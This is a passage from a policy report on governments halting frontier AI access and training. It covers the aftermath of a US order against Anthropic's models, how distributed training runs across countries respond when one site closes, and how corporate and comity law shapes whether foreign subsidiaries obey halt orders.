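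The institute's access did not fully recover when the controls ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first submitting it to the institute for testing, although similar American bodies had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so this could have been an isolated decision. But later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would give the institute its new models. The June order no longer required developers to refuse foreign testers, but it may have made them more cautious.

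### Allied governments and the "kill switch" charge

Britain asked Washington for an exemption and did not get one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers losing tools they had built into their work. The immediate damage was probably limited, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running. But British ministers learned that Washington could remove a system overnight, and that asking for it back might not work.

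The reaction in France was angrier. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch", meaning Washington could turn off the digital services Europe relies on. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, but added that measures should not discriminate against partners.

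Christakis, who recorded these reactions, shared some of the anger. The order sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. It barred a French expert defending a hospital network but did not apply to an American criminal. But he rejected the claim that Washington had aimed a kill switch at Europe. Export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, so an order issued under it will too, whatever its purpose. In the 1990s the US similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it at home. And if officials had wanted to single out Europe, they would hardly have begun by asking Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans as well.

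He is probably right about the motive. But the allies have a stronger complaint about how access was restored than about how it was cut off. When Commerce began choosing who could have Mythos 5 again, it chose American organizations, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. For several days, American defenders had a tool that their British and French counterparts lacked. This could happen without any hostility toward the allies, as long as Washington dealt with its own companies and agencies first.

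### How far the precedent goes

Lutnick's order restricted access to two finished models and did not tell Anthropic to stop training new ones. If a government feared the training run itself, an "is informed" letter could keep the weights in the country and prevent foreign researchers from accessing them. That could slow a developer that depends on foreign talent, but American citizens and permanent residents could continue the run on American machines.

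No other state ordered Anthropic to keep the models running, although Britain lobbied and French politicians protested. By shutting the models down everywhere, Anthropic complied with the US order without disobeying any other government, so no court had to decide which order took precedence. Anthropic could shut the models down within hours because it controlled access to them. It could not have recalled weights that it had already published.

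The order also lasted only eighteen days. Both sides wanted a quick settlement, partly because Anthropic was preparing to go public and the administration did not want to damage confidence in American AI. Foreign governments had little time to pass a law in response, and customers had little time to switch suppliers, but a year-long ban would have given both groups reason to act.

Kessler made clear in July that the bureau might use the power again. According to S&P Global, he told the House committee that developers who stay out of the government's voluntary testing program now know the bureau can restrict who gets their models.

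## If a training run is spread over several countries, does stopping one site stop the run?

Stopping one site usually doesn't stop the run. Developers normally give every site a complete copy of the model, so the others can continue with less total computing power. If the UK closed the example company's British site, which does 30% of the work, a run with 60 days left would need about 86. The other sites might have to pause first, depending on how closely the three work together.

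The example company is ahead of current practice. Large developers already train across several data centers, but no frontier training run is known to have spanned more than one country.

### How sites share a run

Training consists of a very large number of small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of data, and the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The software then changes all the weights slightly.

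In synchronous training, the sites split each batch between them, average their gradients and all make the same change:

w ← w − η × average(g₁, g₂, g₃)

Here w stands for the weights, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ for the gradients from the US, UK and Norwegian sites. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the change. The three copies of the model stay identical, but no site can start the next step until it has received gradients from the other two, so the run can go only as fast as the slowest site.

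DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023. It has two update rules, which Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set out in general form. The inner rule is ordinary training on one site's own copy and its own data, repeated for H steps. In its simplest version, for site m:

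wₘ ← wₘ − η × gₘ

Each site then works out how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point, W. That difference is Δₘ = W − wₘ. The outer rule averages the differences and updates the shared weights:

W ← W − α × average(Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃)

The outer learning rate, α, sets how much of the average change to apply. Every site then starts again from the new W. Real runs use versions of both rules that also carry over some information from earlier steps.

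Suppose a single weight starts at 10, and after H steps it has reached 8 in the US, 9 in the UK and 7 in Norway. The differences are 2, 1 and 3, which average 2, so with α set to 1 the new shared weight is 8. If the UK site is missing, the average of 2 and 3 is 2.5 and the new weight is 7.5. The result is slightly different, but the rule works just as well with two sites.

### How much data has to cross the border

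Suppose the example company's model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. A full exchange sends about 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange at every step, a link has to carry about 1.6 terabits a second. If they exchange every 500 steps, they have 5,000 seconds to send the same amount, and the average rate falls to about 3.2 gigabits a second.

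The larger figure is possible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, as 200 terabits a second, so 1.6 terabits a second would use less than 1% of it. But chips in a synchronous run may sit idle during the exchange, so the company would want it to finish quickly. Finishing in half a second would take 32 terabits a second, about a sixth of the cable's capacity. Distance matters much less, because a signal crosses 6,000 kilometers in 30 milliseconds at the five microseconds per kilometer that Epoch AI uses for optical fiber.

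The smaller figure would fit on a 10-gigabit business internet connection, but it assumes an unusually long gap between exchanges. The original DiLoCo experiments left up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). More recent runs exchange more often. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that exchanged every 30 steps to train a model with 72 billion weights. At that interval the example company would need about 53 gigabits a second on average. Compression can greatly reduce this, and Covenant-72B's participants sent less than 1% of the data an uncompressed exchange would have required.

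### Who trains across several sites

Google has trained its largest models in more than one data center since the first Gemini in 2023. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's report on a later family of models, describes synchronous training on several groups of 8,960 chips "distributed across multiple datacenters". *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) repeats that account. Neither gives the locations, but Epoch AI calls the buildings "nearby".

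OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters of chips, according to the research notes *Multicluster training*. The notes also quote an OpenAI paper that describes the machines used for training as being in one data center or in several "in the same grid". That suggests the sites are fairly close together, although some electricity grids cross borders.

Longer distances are becoming practical. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-weight research model across four regions, all in the United States, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The model was far smaller than a frontier system. In July, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller 2026) still described Google's work on using idle chips across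 its global network as research.

Microsoft may have the clearest means of training across borders. One of its executives said in 2025 that its network could combine data centers "around the world" into one supercomputer, with up to 400 terabits a second of capacity. Such a network would allow a frontier run to cross a border, though the statement doesn't show that any run has done so.

The runs that definitely crossed borders were much smaller. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, by pooling chips from organizations in different countries (Import AI, 2024). The training spanned three continents (The Decoder, *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*). Covenant-72B, completed by March 2026, was larger and let anyone with suitable chips join over the internet. At least 70 participants contributed at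 some point, with about 17 in an average round.

Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. That is roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model xAI released in 2025. In late 2025, computing power for internet-based runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted that the organizers of internet-based runs could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

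A developer could have spread a frontier training run over several countries without announcing it. Developers rarely disclose where they trained a model, and outsiders can locate only some of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026.

Such runs are also likely to be rare for now because developers can often find more electricity without going abroad and dealing with another government. They consider multiple sites mainly because no single place can supply enough. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run using spare capacity near 23 power plants, all in the eastern half of the United States. The network connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Even within one country, Epoch AI expects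 companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get one, partly because several sites mean several sets of permits and regulations.

### What happens when the UK site closes

If the example company's run is tightly synchronized, it stalls when the UK site closes, because the American and Norwegian sites are waiting for a gradient that never arrives. The company then resumes from a checkpoint on the remaining sites, with the US site processing five-sevenths of each batch and the Norwegian site two-sevenths.

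The stall could be short. When a group of chips failed during the *Gemini 2.5* run, Google's software automatically dropped it and carried on with the rest after a delay of tens of seconds. Without this feature, the wait for replacement machines had been ten minutes or more. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but each affected only a small part of the system. Losing 30% of the chips at once would be a much bigger change, and engineers would probably have to adjust the run's settings. If the order gave the company a day's notice, it could save a checkpoint and prepare the new arrangement before the Slough site shut down.

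A loosely coupled run does not need to stall. In the 2026 version of DiLoCo, a central program called the syncer collects changes from the sites and combines whatever arrives. It waits only for a minimum number of sites, which Douillard and colleagues set at one in most of their experiments. With that setting, the run could continue even if two of the three countries halted their sites.

Google tested this design by simulating hardware failures, with models of up to 9 billion weights. A 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks with or without constant failures during training. The researchers also removed entire sites' worth of chips and later brought them back. A halt order would keep a site out for much longer than a typical hardware fault, but the immediate effect on the remaining sites is the same.

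In either case the run slows down. If the remaining sites work at their normal speed and the total work stays the same, the company can estimate the new time remaining by dividing the 60 remaining days by the share of capacity it still has.

| Sites closed | Capacity left | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 80% | 75 |
| UK | 70% | 86 |
| US | 50% | 120 |
| US and UK | 20% | 300 |

The UK order therefore delays the finished model by 26 days. That might help a government that needs time to test an earlier checkpoint or negotiate with Washington. But the order would fail if ministers wanted to prevent the model from being finished at all.

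The Covenant-72B training run had a similar delay. Fewer participants contributed than the organizers had planned for, so the organizers needed a longer schedule to process the same amount of training data. They held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again.

Losing a site might also make the finished model slightly worse, although the evidence is thin. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated sites that repeatedly missed exchanges. When sites in a tiny network missed more than a fifth of exchanges, the final error rose by about 7% if the outages were short and 16% if they were long. A small language model early in its training lost only about 2% when sites missed a fifth of exchanges, but that result comes from single runs. The simulated sites also kept returning with out-of-date weights, which a permanently closed site would not do. A permanent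 closure could do more harm if the site held training data that the others lacked.

There are three situations in which closing one site could interrupt the whole run:

- **The coordinating program is there.** If the syncer runs in London, the other sites can keep training alone, but they cannot combine their results until the company starts another syncer. This need not take long, because the syncer does much less computing than the training sites and uses ordinary processors instead of AI chips. *Gemini 2.5* also depended on one program to coordinate all its chips.
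- **The company has split the model itself.** Some methods give each site different layers of the model, so no site has a complete working copy. Closing the UK site would remove the layers it held, and the others would have to load them from a checkpoint before continuing. Developers have mostly used this approach between distant sites in small experiments.
- **One site does all the learning.** In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts problems and learns from scores on its answers. Many sites can generate the attempts while one updates the weights. In INTELLECT-2, an internet-based run of this type, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the updates. Closing a site that only generates attempts slows the run, but closing the one that updates the weights stops the learning until the company moves that job elsewhere.

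In each of these situations, the company can restart if it has a recent checkpoint outside the UK and is free to use it. The order would cause a longer interruption, but the company would not lose the model.

### Weights and checkpoints at the other sites

The American and Norwegian sites each keep a full set of weights after the UK site closes. Barnett points out that ordinary training also leaves many more copies on separate chips, and many saved checkpoints. Developers rely on this duplication to recover from failures. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google kept spare copies of the first Gemini model in memory and restored the run from an intact one when hardware failed.

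To resume a run where it left off, a site needs the weights, the running averages that the inner and outer rules carry from step to step, and a record of which data the model has already seen. A full checkpoint contains all of this. In Google's 2026 design, the syncer also holds the shared weights and the state of the outer rule, so there is another important copy wherever the syncer is located.

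An abrupt halt therefore destroys very little work. If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps and each step takes ten seconds, the UK site can lose at most its own work from the previous 83 minutes.

The British copy would probably survive too. Switching off the machines clears their working memory but leaves the checkpoints on disk. The UK government could order the subsidiary to delete those checkpoints, but the American and Norwegian copies would remain. Even secure hardware would not guarantee that the British copy was gone because, as Barnett notes, the developer could extract the weights first much more easily than an outsider could.

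The surviving copies also affect what happens when the halt ends. Suppose the UK lifts its order after 30 days. The other sites, running at 70% of normal speed, will have completed the equivalent of 21 days of normal training. In the 2026 design, a returning site gets the latest weights from another site, so Slough would rejoin with a newer model than it had when it closed. If British officials had spent the month testing the old checkpoint, they would be allowing work to resume on a more capable model they had not tested.

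### Why staff may matter more than chips

Software can handle a broken chip, but people still have to decide what to do when the model stops learning properly. About 4.5% of the steps computed for *Gemini 2.5* were repeats or rollbacks related to debugging. When progress began to level off late in the training of Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues found that reducing the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

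Suppose the example company's London researchers designed the run and make these decisions. A UK order that closed the Slough data center but did not restrict the staff would delay the run by 26 days, and the researchers could keep supervising the American and Norwegian machines. An order that barred the 2,000 staff from working on the run anywhere would leave all the chips running. But if a serious problem arose and their American colleagues needed more than 26 days to solve it, the second order would cause the longer delay.

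Nobody has published a measurement of how long such a handover takes. The delay would depend on how many people outside London understood the run, and it may shrink as AI systems do more of the monitoring and debugging. If a company's experts were all in California, losing its London staff would barely slow the run, and losing chips would matter more.

This affects which British powers would be useful. If the experts were in London, an order under the proposed power to direct data centers would take away the company's chips, delaying it by a few weeks, but might leave it with the experts, whom it would find hardest to replace.

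## Must a foreign subsidiary obey its parent's instruction to stop?

A US order to the example company's parent does not, on its own, oblige anyone at the UK subsidiary to stop work. The subsidiary's directors decide, under British law, whether to follow the parent's instruction. They will usually agree, because the parent can replace them. If they don't, the parent can often lock the subsidiary out of the group's computer systems. The parent has much less power when the host government wants the work to continue. French, Dutch and Chinese authorities have each removed part of a company from its owner's control.

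### From the order to the boardroom

Suppose the US government orders the parent to stop the training run at every site. The parent faces American penalties if it leaves the British machines running, so it instructs the subsidiary to shut them down. But the London researchers work for the subsidiary, and its directors must decide whether to comply.

The US government could try to skip these steps by regulating the subsidiary directly. Some US trade regulations apply to any foreign company that Americans own or control. Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, found that the government had been inconsistent in extending its rules to such companies. Its controls on trade with North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia covered foreign subsidiaries, but its sanctions on Rhodesia generally did not, and its 1980 trade embargo on Iran exempted them unless they were banks. Even when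 a US rule covers a subsidiary, the law of the subsidiary's own country still determines its directors' duties.

### What the directors owe the parent

Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must also consider the long-term consequences of their decisions, the employees and the company's reputation, among other things. Section 173 requires them to exercise independent judgment. Directors who closed the Slough site only because the parent company in California told them to would risk breaching section 173, even if closing it was the right decision.

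In practice, the subsidiary's directors could easily justify the decision the parent wants. The parent is the subsidiary's only shareholder, and probably also pays for its research and supplies much of its code. Penalties that ruined the parent would also ruin the subsidiary. And if the directors did breach their duties while the subsidiary was solvent, the parent could usually forgive the breach.

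The subsidiary's directors would need to be more careful if stopping might leave it unable to pay its debts. The UK Supreme Court held in 2022 that directors must consider creditors' interests once a company is insolvent or close to it. Before agreeing to stop, they might therefore ask the parent to guarantee the rent and the wages of 2,000 staff.

A British parent company's instruction can also be formally binding. The standard articles of association (a company's internal rules) let shareholders direct the board by special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes. A sole shareholder can pass one in writing the same day. Section 173 allows directors to act as the articles authorize, so following such a resolution does not breach their duty of independent judgment.

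Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, puts the parent's interests first more openly. The leading case is *Anadarko v. Panhandle*, from 1988. Panhandle had its wholly owned subsidiary Anadarko accept contract changes that favored Panhandle before distributing Anadarko's shares to Panhandle's own shareholders. Anadarko sued once it was independent. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. This rule would help a British parent with a Delaware subsidiary, but the example company's UK subsidiary is subject to British law.

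In Germany, whether a subsidiary must obey depends on its type of company. The shareholders of a GmbH, the usual form for a private company, can instruct its managers, who must comply unless the instruction is unlawful. The management board of an AG, the form most large listed companies use, runs the company on its own responsibility and can refuse shareholders' instructions. A parent can gain the right to instruct an AG by signing a domination agreement with it, but the parent must then cover the AG's losses.

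| Subsidiary | Can the parent give binding instructions? | Can the parent remove the managers? |
|---|---|---|
| UK private company | Yes, under the standard articles | Yes, after notice, or at once if the articles allow |
| Delaware corporation | Not normally, but directors manage it for the parent's benefit | Yes, usually at once |
| German GmbH | Yes | Yes, usually at any time |
| German AG | Only with a domination agreement | Only through the supervisory board, for good cause |

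None of these rules lets a parent require directors to break the law of the host state.

### What the parent can do if they refuse

**The parent can replace the directors.** Under section 168 of the Companies Act, a simple majority of shareholders can remove a director of a UK company by voting at a meeting. The company must normally receive 28 days' notice of the proposal. Directors can delay the vote for up to 49 days, because they have 21 days to call the meeting after the parent demands it and can set a date up to 28 days later. That is most of the 60 days left in the example company's run.

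Few parents rely on this procedure. A wholly owned subsidiary's articles usually let the parent appoint or remove directors by written notice, with immediate effect. Without such a clause, the parent can often appoint extra directors by written resolution and outvote the existing ones the same day. A group can give a subsidiary a board that the parent cannot replace at will, but it has to arrange this in advance.

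If a research subsidiary depends on fees from its parent, the parent could stop paying them, but this is a slow way to stop a training run. The subsidiary may have months of cash, and the data center will keep running if it is already paid for. Withholding the fees might also breach a contract. If it brought the subsidiary close to insolvency, the subsidiary's directors would have to give more weight to creditors, who might prefer to see the model finished and sold.

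**Revoking access** is the fastest method. An administrator in California can disable the London staff's accounts, block their access to the code and cancel the keys that decrypt the weights. The parent needs no director's consent because it runs these systems itself. Anthropic cut off its customers worldwide within about five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026, and a parent could lock out one subsidiary at least as quickly.

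Revoking access only works on what the parent controls. The example company has already copied the weights to Britain. If the Slough machines can read that copy without a key from California, and the subsidiary has its own copy of the training code, the staff could carry on. The subsidiary might also have a contract entitling it to use the parent's systems, in which case an English judge could order the parent to restore access within days. A parent that obeyed would risk penalties in the United States.

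### Fruehauf, 1965

In the best-known case of a subsidiary continuing against its parent's instructions, Fruehauf France agreed in December 1964 to supply truck equipment to Berliet, France's largest truck maker. *Extraterritoriality of Export Controls* (Rizor, 1989) recounts that the US Treasury learned the next month that the trucks were going to China. The Treasury ordered the American parent to suspend the deal. The parent, which owned two-thirds of the French company and controlled five of its eight board seats, told the subsidiary to cancel.

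Berliet refused to cancel and threatened to sue. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40% of the subsidiary's export business, and damages could have exceeded five million francs. More than 600 French employees stood to lose their jobs if the subsidiary collapsed. The three French directors went to a commercial court, which appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary for three months and carry out the contract. The American directors objected that the court had no power to intervene in management on behalf of a minority, but the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

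French judges were normally reluctant to overrule a company's business decisions, but the doctrine of *abus de droit*, or abuse of rights, let them overturn a majority decision that went against the company's interests. The judges in this case concluded that the American directors had acted only to avoid personal liability under US law. They treated the case as a matter of French company law and did not consider whether the US government's order excused the cancellation.

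The Treasury then dropped the matter. It ruled that the parent had not controlled the subsidiary while the administrator was in charge, so neither the parent nor its directors had broken the American rules. The ruling let the US government accept defeat with dignity and gave later parent companies a useful argument.

A court would find it harder to do the same for the example company. The French judges were protecting minority shareholders, and a wholly owned subsidiary has none. The administrator was also able to complete the contract despite the parent's opposition, whereas a training run might depend on code and accounts in California.

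### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

The next major confrontation was over a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration restricted exports of American pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under license. The rules applied even to contracts signed before any controls existed.

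European governments did not share Washington's view of the danger. The European Community (1982) argued in its formal comments that Soviet gas would meet less than 4% of its energy needs even at full flow in 1990. A host state could similarly disagree with the parent company's home state about how dangerous an AI model is.

Dresser France had agreed to build 21 compressors for the project. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) traces its ownership through a Liechtenstein company to Dresser Industries of Dallas. The US government's instruction to stop came through the Dallas parent. On August 23 France issued a requisition order that legally compelled Dresser France to finish and deliver the compressors. *US readies pipeline penalties* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1982) reports that the two leading French opposition groups suggested the order might be illegal. Three days after the order,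 French police supervised the loading of three compressors onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union.

The US Commerce Department requested sanctions two hours after the ship sailed and obtained them that day. They barred Dresser France from any transaction involving goods or technical data exported from the United States. Twelve days later the department narrowed the ban to oil and gas equipment and technology. Even so, Perlow reports that the commerce secretary estimated that Dresser France and three other European companies would each lose between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. He put the loss to American companies at about $600 million.

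The parent company did not try very hard to stop its subsidiary. The two companies sued the Commerce Department together on August 23, the day of the French order (*Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge*, 1982). The US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to block the sanctions while the case continued. The US government's lawyers argued that Dresser France had encouraged the French government to issue the order. They would probably suspect the same of an AI developer if Britain suddenly ordered the developer's subsidiary to finish a profitable model.

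In the Netherlands, a customer's lawsuit had a similar effect without any government order. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had refused to deliver goods because of the American controls. On September 17 the District Court at The Hague held that the controls did not excuse the refusal. The published report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists the grounds for applying US law that the judges considered and found insufficient, including the company's American ownership, US national interests and effects inside the United States. Many training runs have no outside customer waiting for delivery, so a similar lawsuit seems more likely if a halt cuts off access to a finished model.

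Britain used a blocking statute to order four companies to deliver, while Italy and West Germany encouraged their companies to do so. President Reagan lifted the sanctions on subsidiaries in November 1982. Rizor notes that the situation in Poland had not improved and cites an estimate that the June measures alone cost the United States $850 million.

Perlow argued that applying the controls to foreign subsidiaries violated international law, partly because the United States had acted for reasons "less pressing than national security". A government that halted a training run because it feared a catastrophe would have a better argument, although the host state might still disagree about the risk.

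### Nexperia, since 2025

Nexperia is a chipmaker with its headquarters in the Netherlands and a large packaging plant in Dongguan, China. Its owner, Wingtech, is Chinese. Nexperia is therefore a foreign-owned subsidiary in the Netherlands and a foreign parent in China. Wingtech lost control of Nexperia in the Netherlands, and Nexperia then lost control of its Chinese subsidiary.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to gain a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, which is owned by Wingtech, fearing that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. In October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles company disputes, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. It also appointed an official to manage almost all of Nexperia's shares. Wingtech still owned Nexperia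 but could no longer use its votes to run it.

China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations within days of the minister's order. The Chinese unit told its employees they could refuse instructions from the Netherlands. Nexperia then stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese unit turned to local suppliers. Both governments relaxed their measures in November 2025, but the company remained split.

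Each side has since turned to courts in its own country. On September 1, 2026, Wingtech disclosed that a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan (more than $300 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), citing a Wingtech filing, reports that the court also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said the seizures would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

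By early November Nexperia had sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese unit in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia also won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU.

On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims from the Chinese courts, with penalties of up to €300 million for disobeying the new restrictions. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The dispute has been costly for Wingtech's investors, with its share price down more than 70% since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

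The court-appointed officials now intend to ask investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech claims they have proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

The Dutch court could take away Wingtech's votes because Nexperia is a Dutch company, but it could not make managers in Dongguan obey the Dutch headquarters. Nexperia's main leverage over them was its supply of wafers, which they could replace. An AI subsidiary with a copy of the weights might find it easier to carry on alone, at least for a while, because it could keep using them without further supplies from its parent.

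### The example company, in both directions

**The US orders the parent to stop everywhere.** The parent shuts down the American site itself. It leases the Norwegian machines, so it can stop using them without any foreign director's agreement. The remaining 30% of the run is in Britain, where the parent revokes the subsidiary's access and instructs its directors to stop. They would probably agree.

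If the directors refused, and had a working local copy of everything they needed, the subsidiary would take 200 days to finish the remaining 60 days of work, which would give the parent plenty of time to remove them. Even if removal took the full 49 days, the subsidiary would complete only about 15 days' worth of the original run. The parent could still face American penalties for that work, so it would have good reason to replace the directors sooner.

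The US halt could fail if the British government took the directors' side and had the legal power to keep the site running. The parent could then argue, as in the Fruehauf case, that it no longer controlled the subsidiary. The US government might accept this, or it might punish the subsidiary as it punished Dresser France. Losing access to American chips and software would make the site harder to maintain, but would not immediately stop the machines already in Slough.

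**The UK orders only the subsidiary to stop.** Its directors must obey, and the parent cannot get around the order by replacing them, because the new directors would have to obey it too. But the subsidiary cannot remove the parent's directors in California, and it probably cannot disable the parent's accounts. The parent can carry on in the United States and Norway and finish the run in about 86 days.

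The order would do more damage if the subsidiary owned something the parent needed, such as rights to part of the training code. The UK could then forbid the subsidiary to license those rights. But contracts within a group often give the parent ownership of research as soon as staff produce it, so the subsidiary would have little to withhold except its staff's future work. The parent might then offer the London researchers jobs in California. An order that bound only the subsidiary would not stop them from accepting, so ministers who wanted to keep their expertise out of the run would have to restrict the researchers personally.

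## What do courts do when obeying one government breaks another's law?

Courts usually enforce their own government's order and take the foreign law into account when they set the penalty. American courts have occasionally excused a company altogether, but only when a foreign government had required the conduct that broke US law, rather than just allowing or encouraging it.

Comity, the practice by which courts give weight to another state's laws and interests, leaves judges a lot of discretion. In 1895 the US Supreme Court placed it between "absolute obligation" and "mere courtesy and good will". The leading cases since then mostly concern documents or price-fixing, so they apply to a halted training run only by analogy.

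### How good faith affects the penalty

The American rule on penalties comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss holding company had sued to recover more than $100 million in assets that the US government had seized during the Second World War, believing they belonged to the German chemical firm I.G. Farben. A judge ordered the company to produce its Swiss bank's records. Swiss law made that a crime, and the Swiss federal attorney formally confiscated the records, leaving them at the bank but forbidding it to hand them over.

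The company persuaded bank customers and Swiss officials to release more than 190,000 documents, and proposed that a neutral expert search the rest. The trial judge dismissed its claim anyway. The Supreme Court revived the claim but upheld the order to produce the records. It held that the company had disobeyed the order, and that its good faith affected only how the judge could respond. Dismissal was too harsh because the company had been unable to comply, and its failure was not due to "willfulness, bad faith, or any fault".

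A company relying on this rule has to show that foreign law prevents it from complying, that it has tried everything a reasonable person would try, and that it did not create the obstacle itself. The justices warned that a company that had "deliberately courted legal impediments" would be in a weaker position. An AI developer that moved its only full checkpoint to a country because that country forbids the export of weights would probably fail the third requirement. Good faith doesn't remove every disadvantage, because the trial judge could still draw unfavorable conclusions from the missing Swiss records.

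### When a foreign command is a complete defense

Foreign sovereign compulsion is the defense that another government forced the company to do what it did. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware was the first American court to rule directly on it, in *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.* (1970).

Interamerican planned to refine cheap Venezuelan oil in New Jersey and sell the products abroad. In March 1960 Venezuelan officials summoned two oil producers and told them that none of their oil was to reach Interamerican. The officials disliked Interamerican's low prices and the politics of one of its main shareholders. Interamerican sued its suppliers for an illegal boycott and lost without a trial. The judge held that genuine compulsion was a complete defense to antitrust claims, because firms in Venezuela had "no choice but to obey". He accepted evidence of spoken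 instructions and refused to consider whether Venezuelan law authorized them.

The defense fails if the company procured the foreign order, or if the foreign government merely permitted the conduct. Later courts have also required a significant risk of substantial penalties abroad. Under the modern rule, as described in Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion*, the company must generally face severe foreign sanctions and have made a good-faith effort to avoid the conflict. Even then, a judge may reduce the penalty instead of excusing the violation.

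### The five comity factors

In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what to do when foreign law restricts the evidence a party can hand over. The plaintiffs in an American lawsuit over a French-built aircraft wanted technical documents from its state-owned manufacturers. A French law of 1980 forbids disclosing commercial or technical information for use as evidence abroad, unless a treaty or another law allows it. The manufacturers argued that the plaintiffs first had to use the procedures in an international evidence treaty.

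The justices refused to make that a general rule and told judges to weigh the circumstances of each case. They listed five relevant factors:

1. How important the information is to the lawsuit.
2. How specific the request is.
3. Whether the information originated in the United States.
4. Whether there is another way to get it.
5. How far refusing would harm important US interests, or complying would harm important interests of the country where the information is.

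The French law did not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. The law mattered only as evidence of what France wanted to protect and how strongly it wanted to.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four of the nine justices, doubted that judges could do this weighing well. He predicted a "pro-forum bias", meaning that judges would favor their own country's interests and procedures. He also thought the executive branch was better placed to decide when to risk offending another state. In the CLOUD Act of 2018, Congress created a separate comity test for some requests for stored data.

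### What counts as a true conflict

In *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen American states accused London reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, of conspiring to restrict the insurance available in the United States. The reinsurers replied that their conduct was lawful in Britain. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this did not create a true conflict. A true conflict would have existed only if British law had required the reinsurers to do something that US law prohibited, or if they could not have obeyed both countries' laws for some other reason.

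Chinese vitamin makers later met that test. American buyers sued them in 2005 for fixing the price of vitamin C and won a judgment of about $148 million. The companies largely accepted that they had coordinated prices but argued that Chinese law required them to. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in the Chinese government's first official appearance in a US court.

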